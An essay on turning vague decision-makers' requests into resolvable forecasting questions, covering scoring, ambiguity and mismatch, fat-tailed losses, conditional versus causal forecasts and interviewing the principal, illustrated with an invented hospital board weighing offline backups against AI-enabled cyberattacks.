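# What is lost when vague requests become resolvable forecasting questions

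## From a vague request to a resolvable question

A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event. It is a *resolvable question* if rules fixed in advance specify the date on which somebody will check a particular source and declare the answer yes or no. Forecasting tournaments, where people compete to give the most accurate probabilities, use such questions, and so do prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. People who need advice seldom ask resolvable questions. A foreign minister, for example, may want to know whether a neighbouring country is turning aggressive. Somebody has to rewrite that question before forecasters can work on it, and the new version may leave out what the minister wanted to know.

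The *principal* is the person or body who wants the advice and will act on it, and the *request* is what they ask for in their own words. A question writer turns the request into a resolvable question, which is called *operationalization*. Most of that work goes into the *resolution criteria*, which are the rules, sources and deadline that settle the answer. Forecasters then give probabilities, and after the deadline a resolver applies the criteria.

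These people are often strangers to one another. In the forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, intelligence officials at first wrote the questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls that in the third year the job passed to political scientists on his research team. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the *Question writing and submission guidelines* say that users submit questions, volunteer moderators review them, and only the platform's administrators resolve them. The time needed to resolve a question also affects which questions exist, because the administrators reject any that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless it seems important enough to justify the effort.

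In an invented example with invented figures, the board of a hospital group asks its advisers whether AI-enabled cyberattacks are becoming a serious threat, and whether to spend 1 million on offline backups, which are copies of the clinical systems kept off the network, where an intruder cannot reach them. The *intended concept* is the state of the world that the principal, here the board, wants to know about, whether or not anyone can observe it directly. In this example it is C, the event that one of the group's hospitals loses its clinical systems to such an attack in the year from July. The question writer proposes Q: by 30 June, will the national cyber agency publicly attribute at least five hospital intrusions to AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision)? Q is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the intended concept. It resolves just before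 the year covered by C begins, in time for the board to decide whether to buy the backups.

### What vague words conceal

An expert who calls a threat "serious" may mean a very different probability from the one a reader infers, or from what another expert would mean by the same word. In March 1951 the CIA's Board of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65:35 in favour of an attack, but the official's staff had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

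Ordinary users of warnings differ just as widely. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) reports the percentages that people in Scotland attached to "possible", "likely" and "very likely", with 335 responses for each term. The averages were in the expected order, at about 35%, 59% and 79%, but individual answers covered almost the whole scale. Readers therefore cannot tell from the averages what a particular forecaster meant.

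Vague forecasts are also very hard to prove wrong. In November 2010, 23 academics, economists and money managers wrote to the chairman of the US Federal Reserve that his bond-buying policy risked "currency debasement and inflation". Four years later inflation was muted, but Bloomberg News' *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014) found that every signatory willing to comment stood by the letter. One said the inflation had shown up on Wall Street rather than in consumer prices. Another, the historian Niall Ferguson, pointed to the word "risk" and to "the absence of a date". A risk can indeed be real and never materialize, but on that reading no course of prices after 2010 could have counted against the letter. Flat denials can be just as hard to prove wrong. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft said the iPhone had "no chance" of getting "significant market share", and a speaker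 at the New York Fed (2019) observed that whether he was right depended on how one quantifies the two phrases.

Some of Kent's colleagues thought that numbers would only give language a bogus precision. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested a version of that objection on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. When they rounded the numerical probabilities to match common verbal expressions, the forecasts consistently became less accurate, so the finer distinctions had carried information.

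This is good evidence for precise *answers* but weaker evidence for precise *questions*. Kent's colleagues disagreed about the odds of an attack but, by his account, not about what would count as an attack. The forecasts that Friedman and colleagues coarsened were already on resolvable questions. Neither result is evidence about whether the event in the question was the one somebody needed to know about.

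### Scoring an answer

The strongest reason for a precise question is that only a settled answer allows anybody to score the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, define as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

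Lower is better. A forecaster who gives Q a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if Q resolves yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it resolves no. A forecaster who says 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some researchers add up the squares for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and puts the 0.5 forecaster at 0.5.)

Forecasters also get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of yes is q but reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Reporting a higher number to look bold, or a lower one to look prudent, makes the expected score worse.

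Scores add up to track records. The intelligence community's tournament compared five research programs on more than 200 questions. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won, and its best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. Nobody could have shown this with questions like the board's. Forecasters can also use scores to see how accurate they are, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat rapid feedback on accuracy as a prerequisite for learning.

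However, all of this applies only to Q, not to C, because the q in the formula is the forecaster's belief that the criteria will be met. A forecaster might expect a bad year for hospitals but also expect the cyber agency to say little in public. Their honest forecast for Q would then be low, and a board that mistook it for a forecast of C would be reassured even though the forecaster is alarmed.

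### The clairvoyance test

Question writers can check whether a question is precise enough with a test that Metaculus names after Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can see the whole future could say definitively whether the event happened.

"Will the US decline as a world power?" fails. The clairvoyant can see every fleet, treaty and trade balance of 2050 and still cannot answer, because nobody has said which of these facts amount to decline. What is missing is a definition, and more knowledge of the future does not supply one. Metaculus suggests several replacements, among them whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. Now the clairvoyant only has to read a table. (Strictly, the writer should also name the measure. The fund publishes GDP both at market exchange rates and adjusted for differences in prices, and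 on the adjusted measure China is already ahead.)

The board's request fails for the same reason, since "serious threat" has no agreed threshold. Q comes close to passing.

But the test does not assess whether the answer is worth having. The US could fall to second place in GDP and keep its alliances, navy and reserve currency, or stay first and lose all three. Metaculus therefore offers its replacement questions as a group, to capture the theme together.

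### Rigor and relevance

Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Rigorous questions are those that time will settle, within a known period and with no room for argument. Relevant questions bear on big debates, such as whether the eurozone is stable, what Putin intends, or how robust the Chinese political system is. He says relevant questions cannot be used in a forecasting tournament as they stand. The questions that can be used tend to be about small things and are individually easy to dismiss. Spanish bond yields, for example, reveal "not very much" about the viability of the eurozone, in his view. He reports that critics compare this approach to a drunkard looking for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there, and he grants that researchers know far more about measuring accuracy than about measuring the quality of questions.

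Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) write in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* that the specificity required for rigorous resolution "precludes asking 'big' questions". Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) quote the remark in *Future Indices*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. They treat this limitation as one case of an older problem, the gap between what people can measure and what they want to measure.

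That remark covers two different obstacles. Some big questions, like American decline, have no agreed definition, and better drafting helps with that. Others have a fairly specific definition but resolve too late, which better drafting doesn't fix. For example, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defined human extinction through AI as a fall of the world's population below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. That question is useless for scoring anybody this decade.

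Replying to a critic of the forecasting tournament research program, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that its purpose was to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, and that this "required posing rapidly resolvable questions". A question that tests forecasters well has to settle soon and clearly, but its answer doesn't have to matter to a particular board considering a particular purchase.

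The trade-off between rigour and relevance is probably not fixed at the margin. Tetlock wants questions that are both more rigorous and more relevant, and Karger and colleagues propose a portfolio that mixes rigorous questions of doubtful relevance with relevant ones of doubtful resolvability. McCaslin and colleagues have some evidence that resolvable questions can be made more relevant. They drew resolvable questions from interviews with experts and found that those resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative about AI extinction risk as popular AI questions on existing platforms. Only eight forecasters did the rating, and they rated how far they expected an answer to move their own beliefs, so the figure nine deserves little weight. Still, the questions that attract the most forecasters are probably not the most relevant that anyone could write.

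### Ambiguity and mismatch

A question can fail whoever asked for it in two ways, which Juan Gil distinguishes in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021). *Ambiguity* occurs when the question's criteria leave its answer open to dispute. *Mismatch*, which Gil calls misalignment, occurs when the question resolves clearly but its answer doesn't match the concept it was meant to capture.

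Gil's example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. As the date approached, the parties could not tell what "regularly" required, or whether a company's test kitchen that gave the food away counted as a restaurant selling it. They had to appoint an arbiter, who remained unsure of the verdict even after giving it. A platform in this position can let an arbiter decide by the spirit of the question, or resort to *annulment*, which cancels the question because nobody can resolve it fairly. Both options discourage forecasters, because annulment wastes their work and an unpredictable arbiter forces them to predict how the arbiter will rule.

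An example of mismatch is a contract on the exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace. The department declined on grounds of national security, so the contract resolved no.

The clause that caused the trouble was meant to prevent disputes. Metaculus tells its question writers to use authoritative sources and leave little room for discretion, and the Tradesports contract did both. An arbiter with discretion could have looked at the launch and resolved the contract as yes. Gil concludes more generally that there is a trade-off here too, and that where a mismatch looks likely, leaving some ambiguity for a trusted arbiter to resolve may serve the principal better than tight criteria. Whether it does depends heavily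 on the arbiter being trustworthy, since a corrupt one could bet on the question and then use the same discretion to resolve it in their own favor.

When a question's wording doesn't match its intent, who loses depends on whether forecasters notice the mismatch in advance. If they do, they forecast the event as worded, and the principal receives a probability for the wrong event. If they forecast the intended event, the principal gets useful probabilities, but the forecasters lose when the question resolves on its wording. Gil thinks the second outcome is what happened with the missile contract. A principal cannot count on that, because the Brier score and the market payout both reward forecasters who follow the exact wording.

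Forecasters sometimes make the opposite mistake and answer a larger question that they think lies behind the one they were asked. The intelligence community's tournament included a question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat. Tetlock recalls that some forecasters read it as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The teams did find evidence of polonium, so the answer to the actual question was yes. But the finding didn't show whether Israel had killed Arafat, because the polonium could have reached his body in several ways.

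The hospital question has both defects. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a supplier's network and from there into five hospitals. The agency may count that as one intrusion or five, and Q does not define which count applies. Adding a definition would fix that defect but not the other, because Q concerns an agency's public statements about hospitals across the country before July, while C concerns the board's own hospitals after July. The agency might report five break-ins at poorly defended clinics, none of which interrupted care, while the board's hospitals were in no danger. Or, in the months before the board's systems go down, the agency might keep its findings secret, as the Department of Defense did.

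Two probabilities describe how well Q tracks C. The *hit rate* is the probability that Q resolves yes when C holds, and the *false-alarm rate* is the probability that Q resolves yes when C does not hold. If the two are equal, the board learns nothing about C from the answer, even if Q resolves unambiguously.

The question writer could make disputes rarer by counting only intrusions for which a formal agency report names an AI agent as the intruder. But if the agency writes such reports for only a few of the intrusions it knows about, Q will resolve no in many of the years when the board most needed a warning, and the hit rate will fall. The false-alarm rate may fall too. Whether the board benefits depends on how far each rate falls, which the clairvoyance test does not measure.

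## Recording what the decision needs before the request is rewritten

The proposed question, Q, covers only the half of the hospital board's request that concerns the threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Even a perfect forecast of C, the loss of clinical systems at one of the board's own hospitals, would not be enough for the board to decide whether to spend 1 million on offline backups. That decision also depends on what an attack would cost, how much of that cost the backups would prevent, and how soon they could be running. The board's members already know some of this, and it is easiest to ask them before anybody drafts a question.

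### Interviewing the principal

The interview should cover six subjects. The table lists invented answers from the board and what the board would still lack if its advisers reported only a 30% probability of C.

| The interviewer asks about | The board answers | A probability of 30% leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Buy for every hospital, buy for the two largest, or wait a year | How far each option would reduce the harm |
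| Outcomes that matter | Cancelled operations and injured patients, more than stolen records | Whether an attack would hurt patients |
| Size of the loss | 2 million according to the finance director, 10 million according to the medical director | Any amount at all |
| Deadline | The supplier's offer ends on 31 July, and installation takes three months | When in the year the attack would come |
| What would change the choice | Below 10% nobody would buy, and above 50% everybody would | Which of the two directors is right |
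| Who disagrees, and why | The finance director expects a short outage, the medical director a long one | That they disagree about cost and not about probability |

In this example, the forecast doesn't help the board decide because it lies between the two thresholds. The directors can't use any forecast of C to find out how long an outage would last.

The interviewer should put the questions to each member separately before the group discusses them. The wide gap between the odds that Kent's colleagues had in mind came out only because he asked. The interviewer should then ask each member what they would do if the probability were 5%, and what they would do if it were 80%. A member who gives the same answer twice does not need a forecast for this decision. (How much a forecast is worth to the others is a separate calculation, which needs the same answers.)

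Members will probably volunteer their own probabilities. These are worth recording because they expose disagreement, but they are a poor substitute for a forecast. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that putting numbers on their judgments made participants more overconfident, particularly those with the worst judgment. Hospital directors may be no better, and the same caution applies to their guesses about cost. A range with a reason for each end is safer than a single figure.

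The list of six is a proposal, put together from the losses described below, and it still needs a trial of its own.

### The size of the loss

Suppose that C has a probability of 30% and that the backups would prevent the whole loss. If an attack would cost the group 2 million, the expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 million. That is less than the price of the backups, so the board should not buy. If an attack would cost 10 million, the expected loss is 3.0 million and the board should buy. The break-even probability is the price divided by the loss, which gives the 50% and the 10% in the table. (All this assumes that the board cares only about averages. A group that would go bankrupt after losing 10 million has reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.)

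Asking what an attack would "typically" cost does not fix the problem. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost 0.5 million and the tenth costs 50 million. Using the typical cost gives an expected loss of 0.15 million, which is too little to justify buying. But the average attack costs 5.45 million, so the true expected loss is about 1.6 million. The board should buy because of the 50 million attack, even though that attack will most likely never happen.

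The essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb has made this difference the basis of a long quarrel with forecasting tournaments, which grew out of a collaboration with Tetlock. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) separate "binaries", which either happen or do not, from "vanilla" exposures, whose consequences can take many values. An election is a binary, while deaths in a war and a hospital's losses in an attack are vanilla. They write that a few observers in the early twentieth century saw that the great powers of Europe might go to war, but virtually everyone missed that the war would kill some twenty million people. They warn that hedging a vanilla exposure with binary bets "can be disastrous". If the board placed a bet that paid 2 million if C happened, the payout would cover the finance director's outage but only a fifth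 of the medical director's.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, extends the argument with a scene from one of his books. A trader confidently says the market will go up, and his boss then discovers that he has bet on it going down. The trader sees no contradiction. If the market has, for example, a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, "up" is the right forecast, but a bet on "up" loses 2.3% on average.

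The mathematics is short. Let X be the loss, K a threshold, and P(X > K) the probability that the loss exceeds the threshold, which is what a yes-or-no question asks for. It is tempting to multiply the two and treat K × P(X > K) as the expected loss from events above the threshold. The correct figure is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The integral is the expected amount by which losses exceed the threshold K. When large losses are very rare, as with a normal distribution, the integral becomes negligible relative to the first term, K × P(X > K), as K rises. It doesn't when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that P(X > x) falls only in proportion to x^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The integral then equals K × P(X > K)/(α − 1), so the true expected loss is α/(α − 1) times the first term.

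Suppose a question writer asks whether an attack will cost the group more than 1 million, and forecasters correctly answer 30%. The expected loss from attacks above that threshold is 0.6 million if α is 2, and 2.3 million if α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one of his illustrations. Multiplying 30% by 1 million gives only 0.3 million because it treats every such attack as costing exactly 1 million. Based on the expected losses above the threshold alone, the board should decline if α is 2 and buy if it is 1.15, although the same forecast is correct in both cases.

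The probability can even fall while the expected loss rises. If attackers concentrate on fewer and more damaging intrusions, the probability of C might fall from 30% to 20% while the average loss rises from 2 million to 10 million. The forecast would look like good news to the board, but its expected loss would have more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2.0 million.

Taleb concludes that words like "collapse" and "disaster" cannot be treated as yes-or-no events under fat tails, because there is no typical disaster. He compares treating them this way to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. The same criticism applies to Q, which counts five intrusions the same whether they close a ward for an afternoon or a hospital for a month.

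### What Taleb and Tetlock still dispute

By 2022 the collaboration was over, and Taleb and two co-authors had called Tetlock's superforecasting program, which identified and trained exceptionally accurate forecasters, a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the program never set out to estimate the tails of distributions. The tournament's organizers chose questions that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of resolving yes, because forecasters can't show or improve their skill on near-certainties.

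They argue that making forecasts more accurate is a separate task from deciding when to raise an alarm. A more accurate forecaster can catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms. They illustrate this with curves that roughly match results from the tournament. On these curves, a decision maker who wants warning of 84% of the events that happen must accept alarms in 50% of the cases where nothing happens if superforecasters supply the probabilities, and in 67% if regular forecasters do. It is up to the policymaker to decide how many false alarms to accept. On this view, Taleb argues for a very low alarm threshold and Tetlock for better information at any threshold, so the two programs complement each other.

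They also argue that Taleb cannot do without probabilities. Anyone can tell a worst-case story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, so a government that refuses to judge how likely such stories are lets anyone who tells one veto a project. Dismissing any of these stories is a probability judgment, even if the government never writes down a number. They concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping.

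Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, reject the offer. They say the 2013 paper meant "the exact opposite" of complementary, and that skill at predicting the probability "provides no information" on the expected loss. They add an argument about errors. Under a fat tail, a small mistake in a probability corresponds to a large mistake in the size of the event. If α is one half, for instance, a forecaster who is wrong about the probability by a factor of two is wrong about the matching size by a factor of four. They put α for wars and pandemics well below 1, where the expected loss has no finite value at all. (No war can kill more people than there are, so the real expectation is finite. But an estimate of it from past wars would depend almost entirely on the few largest.)

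The two sides hardly differ on the arithmetic. Tetlock and colleagues accept that anyone estimating the risk of a war that kills millions should ask for a whole distribution of outcomes and score it differently. The claim of "no information" goes too far, at least for a hospital. The expected loss is the probability of an attack multiplied by the average cost of one, so a board that has a separate estimate of the cost gains from a better probability. If it has no such estimate, or if the cost is moving in the opposite direction from the probability, Taleb is right and the better probability may mislead it. It is still an open empirical question whether people who forecast ordinary events well also judge rare and enormous ones well. Tetlock and colleagues say nobody had tested their teams on that.

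Taleb and colleagues also ask whether anyone can prove that refining the estimate of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% makes a practical difference. That depends on the decision. The refinement makes no difference to the board if the loss is 2 million or 10 million. If the loss is 6.25 million, the break-even probability is 16%, and the refinement reverses the board's choice by raising the expected loss from 0.94 to 1.06 million. Even then, the board gains only about 0.06 million by choosing correctly, because the two options are almost equally good near the threshold.

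Extra accuracy is worth more when the stakes are larger. Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, quote Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, who estimates that one percentage point of accuracy on decisions as costly as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would be worth "tens of billions of dollars". That matches one per cent of a cost of several trillion dollars. But governments would gain that value only if the extra accuracy changed what they did, so the interviewer has to ask whether it would.

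### Timing and reasons

C covers a whole year, so its probability doesn't show when in the year an attack would come. The timing matters because the backups take three months to install. If an attack would cost 4 million, the expected loss over the year is 1.2 million, and the board should buy the backups if they could prevent all of it. But if the attack is equally likely to come at any time, the backups will arrive too late for a quarter of the risk and can prevent an expected loss of only 0.9 million, so the board should not buy. An interviewer who had asked about installation would know to request separate forecasts for the first three months and the remaining nine.

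A bare number also leaves out the forecaster's reasons. Two forecasters may both say 30%, one because staff reuse their passwords and the other because a supplier's software already contains an intruder's code. Backups help a good deal against the first attack, but after the second the hospital may restore the intruder's code along with its data. The board can also use the reasons to decide what news to watch for, such as a warning about that supplier.

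It is less clear how much the absence of reasons puts decision makers off. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals about why US intelligence agencies made so little use of crowd forecasts. One said that intelligence readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, but only two named a lack of transparency as an obstacle. When asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most wanted to know how the platform worked, and fewer asked for the evidence behind the forecast.

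### A conditional forecast is not the effect of acting

The board also wants to know what will happen if it acts. The obvious way to make that resolvable is to ask for two *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of one event if another occurs. One forecast would give the probability of a breach at a hospital that has had a security review, and the other the probability at a hospital that hasn't. Even if both questions resolve without dispute and both forecasts are exactly right, comparing them can mislead the board about what a review would do.

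Suppose there are 2,000 hospitals, half with weak security and half with sound security. Reviewers reach 80% of the weak ones and 20% of the sound ones. A review halves the risk of a breach, from 40% to 20% at a weak hospital and from 5% to 2.5% at a sound one.

| | Reviewed | Breached | Not reviewed | Breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Sound | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
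| All | 1,000 | 165 (16.5%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |

Reviews lower the risk of a breach at every hospital that gets one, but reviewed hospitals still suffer more breaches because the reviewers went mostly to weak ones. A board deciding whether to accept a review needs to know how much the review would change its own hospital's risk. If the board relied on the bottom row, it would refuse a review that would halve that risk. An insurer that knows only whether a hospital has had a review should use the bottom row and price its policy on 16.5% for reviewed hospitals and 12% for the others.

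The blogger Dynomight makes the general point in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a critique of the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let conditional prediction markets choose policies. Such a market estimates P(A|B), the probability of A when one observes B, but a decision needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A when somebody brings B about. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner and richer and smoke less, and randomized trials suggest that the vitamin does little. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, gives a case with the same structure as the hospitals. In its imaginary market, the chance of a nuclear attack on the US is one in three if Hillary Clinton wins an election, only because both events depend partly on whether Kim Jong-un still rules North Korea.

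A forecast about the board's own hospitals can also be skewed by what the board's choice seems to reveal about the risk. Forecasters who hear that the board has bought backups may suspect that its engineers have found a weakness, and raise their probability of an attack. The forecast conditional on buying would then be higher than the forecast conditional on not buying, even though the backups did not make an attack more likely.

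Random assignment removes the distortion. If a national agency drew lots to decide which 1,000 hospitals to review, about half the hospitals in each group would be weak. The breach rate would be 11.25% among reviewed hospitals and 22.5% among the rest, which would show that reviews halve the rate. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed hospitals separately among the weak and the sound would also show this, provided somebody had recorded which hospitals were weak before the reviews. A question writer can instead make the question causal by asking how many breaches would follow in each group if lots decided which hospitals were reviewed. Forecasters can answer that, but nobody can score their answers unless the agency actually draws lots.

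Hanson calls the distortion "decision selection bias", and in *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that it is rare in markets used to advise on decisions. It arises, he says, only when the decision maker uses information that the prices do not reflect, so the remedy is to share that information with the traders or let the decision makers trade. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. One reader objected that the forecast would then have to be conditional on the random rejection itself. The hospital figures support the objection. If the agency cancels 50 of the 1,000 reviews at random, the breach rate among all hospitals without a review rises only from 12% to 13%, still below the 16.5% for reviewed hospitals. Among the 50 alone it is 33%, twice the rate for reviewed hospitals, so random rejection works only if the question is limited to the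 hospitals whose reviews were cancelled at random.

Dynomight argues that prices can fail to match causal effects even when the market makes the decision. Suppose a market will choose which of two coins to toss. A contract on the chosen coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and contracts on the other coin are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of never landing heads. A trader should still pay more for B, because if other traders discover that B never lands heads, they will bid its price down, the market won't choose it, and its buyers will get refunds. A commenter replied that the argument fails for any bid large enough to make the market choose B, since that trader can no longer count on a refund. Neither side had proved in general when prices would match causal effects. The answer matters little for a hospital board,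 because its engineers will know things that forecasters don't and it won't let a market decide.

Paying forecasters raises a related difficulty. Once the board has chosen, nobody can learn what the other option would have led to, so nobody can score the forecast for it, and an expert may distort that forecast to steer the choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the standard solution, which is to choose partly at random so that every option has some chance of being tried. The decision-maker must then sometimes take an action that the forecasts rank as worse. The paper instead proposes asking for forecasts of a proxy and choosing on those without randomizing, which makes the decision depend on how well the proxy was chosen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes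 paying forecasters mainly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a bonus for accuracy too small to tempt them into recommending the wrong action. To set the bonus, the decision-maker must know the smallest difference in value between any two options, and a board that knew this would have little need for forecasts.

A board making a single purchase cannot run a useful lottery, but it can separately ask forecasters how likely an attack is if it does nothing and ask its engineers how fast they could restore the systems from offline copies. The engineers could answer much of the second question within a week by running a drill.

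### The question nobody asked

So far the interviewer has accepted the board's focus on AI, but offline backups work just as well after an ordinary criminal attack or a botched software update. Suppose that the group also has a 15% chance of losing its systems in one of those ways, that it will lose them at most once in the year, and that any loss would cost 3 million. The expected loss from AI attacks alone is 0.9 million, which is too little to justify the backups, but the expected loss from all causes is 1.35 million, which is enough. The board may still want to know about C for other reasons, but the purchase depends on a wider event that its request left out, the loss of systems from any cause. The interviewer would find this event by asking what else could cause the same harm.

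A principal may also not know which risk to ask about. One practitioner, who moved from a finance ministry to running forecasting workshops for government teams, reports that senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at. He also reports that users tell the builders of AI forecasting tools that they would rather have help finding the right questions than a probability. In his experience, numbers help most when they reveal that two people in the same room are 40 percentage points apart. He has seen both sides of the exchange, but he competes for funding with the forecasting platforms he criticizes, and he does not say how many officials he is describing or how many others did know what to ask.

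Research on how policymakers use forecasts supports part of his account. The US intelligence agencies' internal prediction market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people between 2010 and 2020. One person Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market in that time. Of the 25 interviewees, 56% attributed the low uptake partly to lack of interest, mostly among decision makers. One thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true of the hospital board's choice, whether the loss would be 2 million or 10 million.

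The 56% figure is loose. Samotin and colleagues found most of their interviewees through their own contacts, recorded what those people believed the causes were, and counted an answer towards an explanation if any one of the three thought it related. More interviewees, 60%, blamed bureaucratic politics, and many thought that one senior champion could have overcome the lack of interest. Two proposed taking questions from the National Security Strategy or from the National Security Council's own requests to analysts. If that would help, at least some officials already had questions that the people running the market were not asking.

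Companies seem to have had similar trouble. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* reports that most organizations that tried internal prediction markets gave them up. It cites a review by Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, who say one reason is that informative questions relevant to important decisions are hard and slow to write. They also list the time forecasting takes and the embarrassment it can cause managers, so better questions alone might not have kept the markets going.

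In experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, though, professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. These were survey responses with nothing at stake, but they suggest that a probability can affect a choice when the two are presented together. None of these studies measured how often officials fail to ask about the risk that matters most, so the practitioner's report is the only evidence here on that point.

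An interview also brings analysts and decision makers closer together than some intelligence traditions allow. The standard American model, which Kent outlined, keeps the two apart to protect the analysts' objectivity. fp21, a foreign policy reform group, notes that decades of reviews have recommended closer collaboration. In the hospital, a finance director who doesn't want to spend the money might let the interviewer know which answer would be welcome. The board can limit this risk by helping to choose the questions and then staying away from the forecasters until they have answered.

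## How people and AI systems write the question

Human question writers often begin with something a particular person wants to know. AI systems now write forecasting questions by the thousand, mostly starting from a news article or a research paper, and their designers usually want the questions for testing or training forecasters. Both kinds of writer choose a measurable event, set a threshold and a date, and discard drafts that fail certain checks, and what gets lost depends on those checks.

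### Drafting by hand

When McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts about AI extinction risk, the experts described warning signs in loose terms, such as "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is the study of how AI models work internally). A separate team turned these descriptions into resolvable questions, because the researchers thought that drafting criteria would waste interview time and that experts had no particular advantage at it.

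Under the team's template, the writer first thinks of several distinct versions of the question, then judges each by how fully and efficiently it captures the expert's meaning, when it would wrongly resolve yes or no, how easy it would be to resolve, and how much mental effort it demands from forecasters. Colleagues comment on the drafts, and the interviewer, who heard the expert's explanation, has the final say. The team could also send the expert a summary for feedback.

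The table applies the template to the hospital board's request, with two invented alternatives to Q.

| Draft, resolving on 30 June | Captures | Wrong yes | Wrong no | Resolving it | Effort for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q: the cyber agency attributes at least five hospital intrusions to AI agents | Attackers' use of AI | Five break-ins at clinics, with no effect on care | The agency keeps its findings secret | Check one source | Low |
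| A cyberattack makes some hospital cancel operations for three days | Harm to patients | An old-fashioned attack on one badly defended hospital | Intruders are inside several hospitals but have not struck yet | Compare press reports | Low |
| Most of a panel of ten security specialists put C above 30% | Risk to the board's own hospitals | The panel overreacts to a recent headline | The panel has not heard of a new method of attack | Recruit and pay a panel | High, because they must predict opinions |

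Q is the easiest to resolve, but the template has no weights for its columns, so the choice depends on who makes it. An interviewer who remembers that the board worries most about cancelled operations might prefer the second draft.

Besides trying to capture the expert's intent, the institute's writers adjusted thresholds and removed conditions that made a yes or a no too unlikely, because people can expect to learn little from a question whose answer is nearly certain. They report that these changes usually made the questions simpler and the events in them more probable.

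McCaslin and colleagues printed each expert's prompt beside the finished question. One expert's warning sign was that the heads of safety at four AI organizations would put the probability of extinction at 95% if somebody trained an artificial general intelligence with existing methods. The finished question resolves yes if their median answer is above 50%. This makes a yes easier to reach, but it may alarm the expert much less.

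Another expert's prompt described AI systems locking many people out of an important part of life, followed by an insufficient response. The writers set careful thresholds for the lockout, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, but dropped the condition about the response. A government that repaired the fault within a week would therefore count the same as one that ignored it. Yet both groups of raters found this the most informative of the questions resolving by 2030. The writers kept a similar condition in a question for 2050, where a panel of experts would judge whether the world's response had reduced the risk of a repeat. That condition makes the question harder to resolve, because somebody has to convene the panel.

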